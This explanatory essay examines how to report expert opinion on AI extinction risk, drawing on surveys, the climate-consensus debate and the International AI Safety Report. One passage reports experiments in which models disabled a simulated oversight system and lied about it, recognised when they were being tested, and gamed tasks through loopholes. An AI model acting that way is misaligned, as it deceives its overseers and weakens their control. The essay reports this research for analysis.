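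Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction without using probabilities. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they call a measure extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they demand. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but warn that governments can overreach. For example, the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and encryption later made online banking possible.

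They would rather help hospitals and power grids find their security holes, and improve screening of synthetic biology orders. These measures would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. In the joint essay for Asterisk, both camps also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that current AI should not run critical systems on its own, and that independent auditors should check the most advanced models. A reader can support all of this without deciding which camp is right about extinction.

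### Five questions about a dismissal

These questions can help a reader estimate how often a critic would dismiss a claim both if it were true and if it were false. They work equally well for someone who says disaster is certain.

1. Which claim does the critic reject? Someone who says that AI won't kill everyone by 2030 may still accept claims 1 to 4.
2. What does the critic know that bears on that claim? An engineer's doubts about whether present methods can produce superintelligence deserve more weight than the same engineer's confidence that governments would step in in time.
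3. What has the critic read? A critic who can state the best argument for the claim and say where it fails has probably examined it. If the critic has missed something important, the reader should ask what they would say after seeing it.
4. Did the critic reach this view independently? A critic who is repeating a colleague adds little to what the colleague has already said.
5. What would change the critic's mind? Narayanan and Kapoor have named a development that would count against them. If a critic can't name anything, they might well have dismissed the claim whether or not it was true, and the reader should barely move.

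## When can a claim about AI risk be called uncontroversial?

When we call a claim uncontroversial, we tell people they can accept it without hearing the arguments. Of the six claims about AI risk, claim 2, that the possibility of disaster deserves serious research, comes closest to being uncontroversial. The other five are in dispute. Only the extreme version of claim 5, that disaster is nearly certain, could arguably be called fringe, because so few AI researchers visibly support it.

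### Four standards that can come apart

People who call something uncontroversial may mean any of these:

1. Nearly all the relevant experts agree.
2. No expert of standing publishes against the claim.
3. Official assessments state it without qualification.
4. Experts who deny it lose reputation.

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller asks when outsiders may trust a scientific consensus, and his examples show how far these standards can diverge. Nearly all scientists accept that HIV causes AIDS, and universities teach it as fact, yet the biologist Peter Duesberg wrote a book against it. Miller still counts this as a consensus, because large groups almost never agree completely. If one dissenter were enough to make a claim controversial, almost every claim would be controversial. For example, if each of 100 people is 95 per cent likely to accept a claim,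 independently of the others, the chance that all 100 accept it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, but the chance that at least 90 accept it is about 99 per cent.

A consensus statement can hide a real dispute. In 1956 leading geneticists drafted one on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences, although they disagreed sharply about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they thought the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty. Penalties for dissent can also make agreement misleading. Soviet scientists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation risked the Gulag, so agreement among scientists there was weak evidence for the theory.

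Experts can also sincerely agree on a claim, making it uncontroversial, and still be wrong. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist seemed to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria were to blame, and its supporters had much lower status. Drug companies also had little reason to promote it, since patients took antacids continuously but would need antibiotics only once. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and then cured himself. He later shared a Nobel prize for discovering its role in ulcers.

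### Measuring agreement about the climate

Climate science is the field where people have tried hardest to measure a consensus. By 2004 several official bodies had stated that human activity was warming the planet. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes read the abstracts of 928 papers on climate change published between 1993 and 2003 to check whether these statements left out legitimate dissent. She judged that 75 per cent of the papers accepted the official position, openly or by implication, and that none disagreed with it. The other 25 per cent dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

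She reached 75 per cent by assuming that anyone studying the effects of climate change, or ways to limit it, accepted that humans were causing it. A later team applied a stricter rule to 894 similar abstracts from the same years and found that only 28 per cent endorsed that position. They also found no paper that rejected it, and this more important result didn't depend on which rule was used.

That team, Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, went on to sort 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Two volunteers rated each abstract without seeing who wrote it or where it appeared. They disagreed at first about a third of the ratings on endorsement. After comparing their reasons they still disagreed about 16 per cent, which a third person decided. The results were:

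| Position on whether humans are causing global warming | Share of abstracts |
|---|---|
| No position | 66.4% |
| Endorses | 32.6% |
| Rejects | 0.7% |
| Uncertain | 0.3% |

The famous figure of 97 per cent excludes abstracts that took no position. It is the 3,896 endorsements divided by the 4,014 abstracts that took one.

The economist Richard Tol became the study's main critic. In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014), he argues that the sample was unrepresentative and included many irrelevant papers, and that the data were poor. *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) adds that the team didn't explain how it kept the raters independent of one another. This is a fair complaint, since the raters were volunteers from a website that defends the consensus, and they accepted it themselves. In *Reply to ‘Quantifying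 the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2014), the team answered that Tol's slightly lower estimate came from a calculation error that added about 300 nonexistent rejections of the consensus. The team also noted that Tol agrees the literature "overwhelmingly supports" human-caused warming.

The two sides also disagreed about the two-thirds of abstracts that took no position. At one point Tol treated them as failing to endorse the consensus. Cook, Oreskes and colleagues (2016), in *Consensus on consensus*, reply that the same method would show no consensus on plate tectonics, because scientists rarely restate what everyone in their field accepts. The 2013 study offers some support for this, since authors who rated their own papers in full said that more than half of those with a neutral abstract endorsed the consensus.

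Of the authors the team emailed, only 14 per cent replied, about the same rate as in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Their ratings are credible mainly because they match the evidence from the abstracts, which didn't depend on replies. Cook and colleagues also report that six separate studies found 90 to 100 per cent agreement among publishing climate scientists, although members of their own team carried out those studies.

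Counting abstracts, as was done for climate change, could not show whether AI researchers agree about the danger. A paper on image recognition would not mention human extinction whether its author thought it likely or absurd, because extinction is irrelevant to the paper's subject. Silence on a question suggests agreement only after a field has thoroughly debated it. Surveys are therefore the main evidence about AI researchers' opinions, and there is no independent check on them like the one abstracts provided for climate surveys.

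The climate consensus is also narrower than people often assume. In a passage that the economics website Econlib quotes, Tol complains that others cited the 2013 study as evidence of a consensus on the dangers of climate change or the need for a policy, though the team had investigated neither. He is right about the study's scope. Agreement that humans are warming the planet does not directly show how bad the results will be or what governments should do. Likewise, agreement on claim 1 does not directly establish claims 3 and 6.

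### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest equivalent for AI to the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which inform governments about climate research. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026.

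More than 30 people wrote the second edition, and a panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed it. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. Reviewers also came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Sayash Kapoor helped to write it, and its senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. This mix is some evidence against the bias a sceptic might expect because Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

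According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government, and the national experts gave only technical feedback, so it would be wrong to say that 30 countries endorse its account of the danger. It is useful as evidence of expert opinion because people who disagree so strongly all had a chance to object to the wording.

The section that bears most directly on extinction is about loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or could do so only at extreme cost. The wording has changed with each edition:

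| Edition | How it describes expert opinion on loss of control |
|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | The likelihood of extreme failures is "highly contentious" |
| January 2025 | Some think it implausible, some think it likely, and some think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe |
| February 2026 | Some think it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe |

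*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) attributed concern to "a subset of researchers". The 2026 edition calls the two sides "some experts" and "others". No edition gives the number of experts on each side, so the change in wording doesn't show that opinion has shifted. The 2026 wording also groups someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain with someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent and thinks that is worth preparing for. It can't support any statement about how many experts accept claim 3 or claim 5.

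Nobody can cite the assessment by Bengio and colleagues to show that the danger is settled or that the worry is fringe. They write that expert opinion on the danger's likelihood "varies greatly", but they devote a full section to loss of control, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, and report that some experts take seriously outcomes as severe as human extinction.

Experts end up so far apart on the chance of losing control of AI because it depends on three steps. AI would have to become capable of undermining human control, it would have to tend to use that ability, and people would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert gives each step a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The combined chance is 0.7^3, or about 34 per cent. Another expert who gives each step a 30 per cent chance arrives at 0.3^3, or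 2.7 per cent. Their estimates for each step differ by a factor of a little over two, but their conclusions differ by a factor of almost 13.

The claim that current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control was close to officially settled. The 2025 edition reported a "broad consensus" on it, and the 2026 edition states it without qualification. But the evidence in the 2026 edition stops in December 2025, when Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and often lost track of their progress. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which lasted several days, falls well short of a permanent loss of control. Still, it shows how quickly an uncontroversial statement about AI can become outdated, so anyone who repeats one should say when it was made.

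### When does agreement show knowledge?

Miller argues that outsiders should trust a consensus when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. Other possible explanations include luck, a common bias and a deliberate decision to present a united front. He thinks knowledge is the most likely explanation if the experts share standards, rely on varied evidence and come from diverse social backgrounds. These conditions are matters of degree. If a consensus doesn't meet them, the claim may still be true, but people should judge it by the experts' reasons rather than by their agreement.

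*Shared standards* means that the experts understand the claim in the same way and agree on what would count as evidence for it. Miller's example of a failure is a United Nations document on population, drafted in Cairo in 1994. According to one study, delegates could all accept it because terms such as "family planning" and "women's empowerment" were open to different interpretations. Support for AI safety research has some of the same weakness, because the AI Impacts survey defined it so broadly that a person worried about faulty medical software and a person worried about extinction could both ask for more of it. AI researchers share many standards for testing present systems but far fewer for judging arguments about future ones, as the split between engineering and philosophical approaches to safety shows.

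*Varied evidence* means that different methods point to the same conclusion and that nobody has suppressed evidence against it. In AI research, the evidence comes closest to meeting this condition for the narrow claim that models sometimes work around the people supervising them. In laboratory experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. Developers and outside evaluators have separately found that models can often tell when they are being tested. Other models find loopholes that let them score well without doing the task.

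These results are a good reason to study the problem (claim 2), but they don't establish claim 3. Models that misbehaved in the experiments usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and Bengio and colleagues conclude there is too little evidence to tell whether today's behaviour would grow into a loss of control.

*Social diversity* guards against a shared interest or prejudice that nobody in the group has noticed. Miller imagines several kinds of study that all find passive smoking harmless, but that all turn out to have been funded by tobacco companies. Their agreement would not be convincing, however varied the studies were. Claim 2 has support from people with very different interests, including scientists at AI companies, some of those companies' academic critics, and researchers in several countries. The best-known defenders of claim 5 all run the same institute. Even for claim 2,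 more support from people with no stake in the field would be valuable.

The field therefore partly meets Miller's conditions for claim 2. The conditions hardly apply to claims 3 to 6, because there is no consensus to explain.

The Singapore Consensus documents, which list research priorities from an international conference on AI, reflect the same division. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that experts have reached no consensus on the likelihood of loss of control, and gives this as a reason to develop better methods of assessing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still includes loss of control among its priorities, so people who disagreed about how likely it is were able to agree that it should be studied.

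### Wikipedia's rule for fringe theories

Wikipedia's fringe theories guideline, which CAPipedia reproduces, defines a fringe theory as one that "departs significantly from the prevailing views" in its field. Under the guideline, editors should describe such a theory in proportion to its support among scholars. They shouldn't label a hypothesis pseudoscience if it has a substantial following and scholars still reasonably debate it.

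In 2003, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested a way to separate minority views from fringe ones. He wrote that if a significant minority holds a view, it should be easy to name prominent adherents. If only an extremely small minority holds it, he wrote, the view doesn't belong in the encyclopedia, whether or not it is true, except perhaps in an article of its own.

Claim 3 easily passes Wales's test, since Hinton and Bengio both accept it. Yann LeCun's view that the risk is effectively zero passes too, so neither side can fairly call the other fringe. Claim 5 is harder to judge, because Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are prominent mainly for defending it. Russell comes close to accepting that disaster is likely under the present approach, but he hasn't called it nearly certain. The test is lenient, because in such a large field one can find a few eminent supporters for almost any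 claim. It works best alongside surveys.

Under the guideline, editors should also compare a view with opinion in the whole surrounding field, not only among specialists or supporters, so a poll of only people who work on existential risk can't show that claim 3 is mainstream. Editors should also remember that a field may have neither accepted nor rejected an idea because it hasn't considered it. This may best describe many AI researchers' position on the detailed case for extinction, since most respondents in Field's survey barely knew its central term.

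The guideline doesn't help much with claim 6. The Wikipedia essay *What FRINGE is not*, which is advice from editors and not an official rule, says that "fringe" applies to scholarship and science, not to politics or opinions. Whether to halt AI development depends partly on what people are willing to risk or give up, so a halt could be an unpopular policy without being a fringe theory. The same is true of the part of claim 4 that depends on values.

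### The six claims against the four standards

| Claim | Do nearly all experts agree? | Do experts of standing dispute it? | Official wording | Does denying it cost reputation? | Fair description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Danger is possible | Unclear. 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but 36% of language researchers who took a side called a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible | Yes, including LeCun | "Some experts" take extinction seriously | No | Widely held but disputed |
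| 2. It deserves research | No, but large majorities do. 70% wanted more priority for safety research and 77% said technical researchers should be concerned | A few, mostly over how much research | A listed research priority | Not clearly | Broadly accepted |
| 3. The chance is at least a few per cent | No. About half, after a rough allowance for non-response | Yes, including Marcus | Opinion "varies greatly" | No | Contested |
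| 4. It should be a top global priority | No. Hundreds signed the 2023 statement, but 3% named extinction as their main worry | Yes, including Narayanan and Kapoor | No policy recommendation | No | Contested, and partly a matter of values |
| 5. Disaster is likely or nearly certain by default | No. About 10% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance | Yes, many | Listed as one opinion in 2025, but not separately in 2026 | No | Minority view |
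| 6. Development should slow or stop | Unclear. 35% preferred slower progress in 2023, and more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier work in a 2026 survey | Yes, many | No policy recommendation | No | Contested policy |

The surveys mostly show broad agreement on research, wide division over probability and little support for near-certain disaster, but the agreement on research is weaker than defenders of the worry sometimes suggest. Seventy per cent of researchers surveyed wanted safety research to have higher priority, well below the 97 per cent agreement in climate science, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The 70 per cent excludes researchers who accept claim 2 but think safety research already has the right priority, while the survey's broad definition of safety research may have inflated the figure. It is safe to say that most AI researchers support more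 safety research, but not that no serious researcher disputes the need to study extinction.

The figure for claim 5 is only a rough guide, because AI Impacts didn't ask people to assume that developers would carry on as they do now. But claim 5 would be a majority view only if a great many researchers were counting on governments to step in.

Claim 6 has more support than claim 5, although it comes last in the list, because people can want a slowdown without expecting disaster.

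None of the six claims is uncontroversial in the sense that denying it would damage a person's reputation. LeCun and Jensen Huang publicly dismiss the risk of extinction and remain among the most prominent people in the industry. The 2025 interviews suggested that in some universities, people seem instead to hurt their reputations by raising the idea of an intelligence explosion. Because the reputational damage varies by workplace, an outsider can learn more from it about the workplaces than about AI.

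### Two ways to misreport expert opinion

A person can want research into a danger because nobody knows whether it is real, so supporting AI safety research doesn't imply expecting catastrophe. Defenders of the worry sometimes still treat claim 5 as mainstream because claim 2 is. They might cite the large majority who want more safety research and the names on the 2023 statement, and conclude that AI scientists expect humanity to die.

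Critics make the opposite mistake when they call claim 2 fringe because claim 5 has few supporters. They might quote Yudkowsky's most alarming prediction, observe correctly that most AI researchers don't share it, and conclude that people in the field see nothing to study. But Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor all reject the alarm and still support research.

Both mistakes come from ignoring which claim implies the other. Anyone who thinks disaster has at least a 5 per cent chance must think it possible, so support for claim 3 counts as support for claim 1, and anyone who rejects claim 1 must also reject claim 3. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone can think disaster possible but give it less than a 5 per cent chance. A survey result can therefore show the minimum support for a weaker claim or the maximum support for a stronger one, provided both claims concern the same outcome under the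 same conditions.

The mistakes also have different consequences. A government that believes experts expect near-certain disaster may adopt emergency measures that most of them haven't called for, while one that believes only cranks worry may refuse to fund research that most AI researchers want.

### Sentences that report the evidence fairly

An accurate sentence names the group, the date and the claim, and keeps close to the question people answered. These would be fair as of December 2026:

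- **On research:** "In a 2023 survey, 70 per cent of the AI researchers who answered wanted society to give AI safety research more priority."
- **On probability:** "In the same survey, 58 per cent of respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task. About 85 per cent of those invited did not respond."
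- **On loss of control:** "Experts disagree about whether AI could permanently escape human control. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to prepare for."
- **On near-certain disaster:** "Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Surveys suggest that most AI researchers put the risk much lower."
- **On slowing down:** "Many AI researchers favour slower development, but the share varies between surveys that asked different questions, and wanting a slowdown does not mean expecting extinction."

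"Experts warn that AI could end humanity" is also true, but readers can't tell whether it means five experts or most of the field. "Most experts dismiss the risk" is just as vague and probably false, given how many experts put the chance at 5 per cent or more.

CAPipedia's fringe theories guideline warns editors that attributing a plain fact to one person can make it look like a private opinion. For example, "Bengio believes that models sometimes disable oversight in experiments" would be misleading, because researchers have observed this and published their results. But "Bengio believes that AI might cause human extinction" needs his name, because other experts of equal standing believe that it won't.
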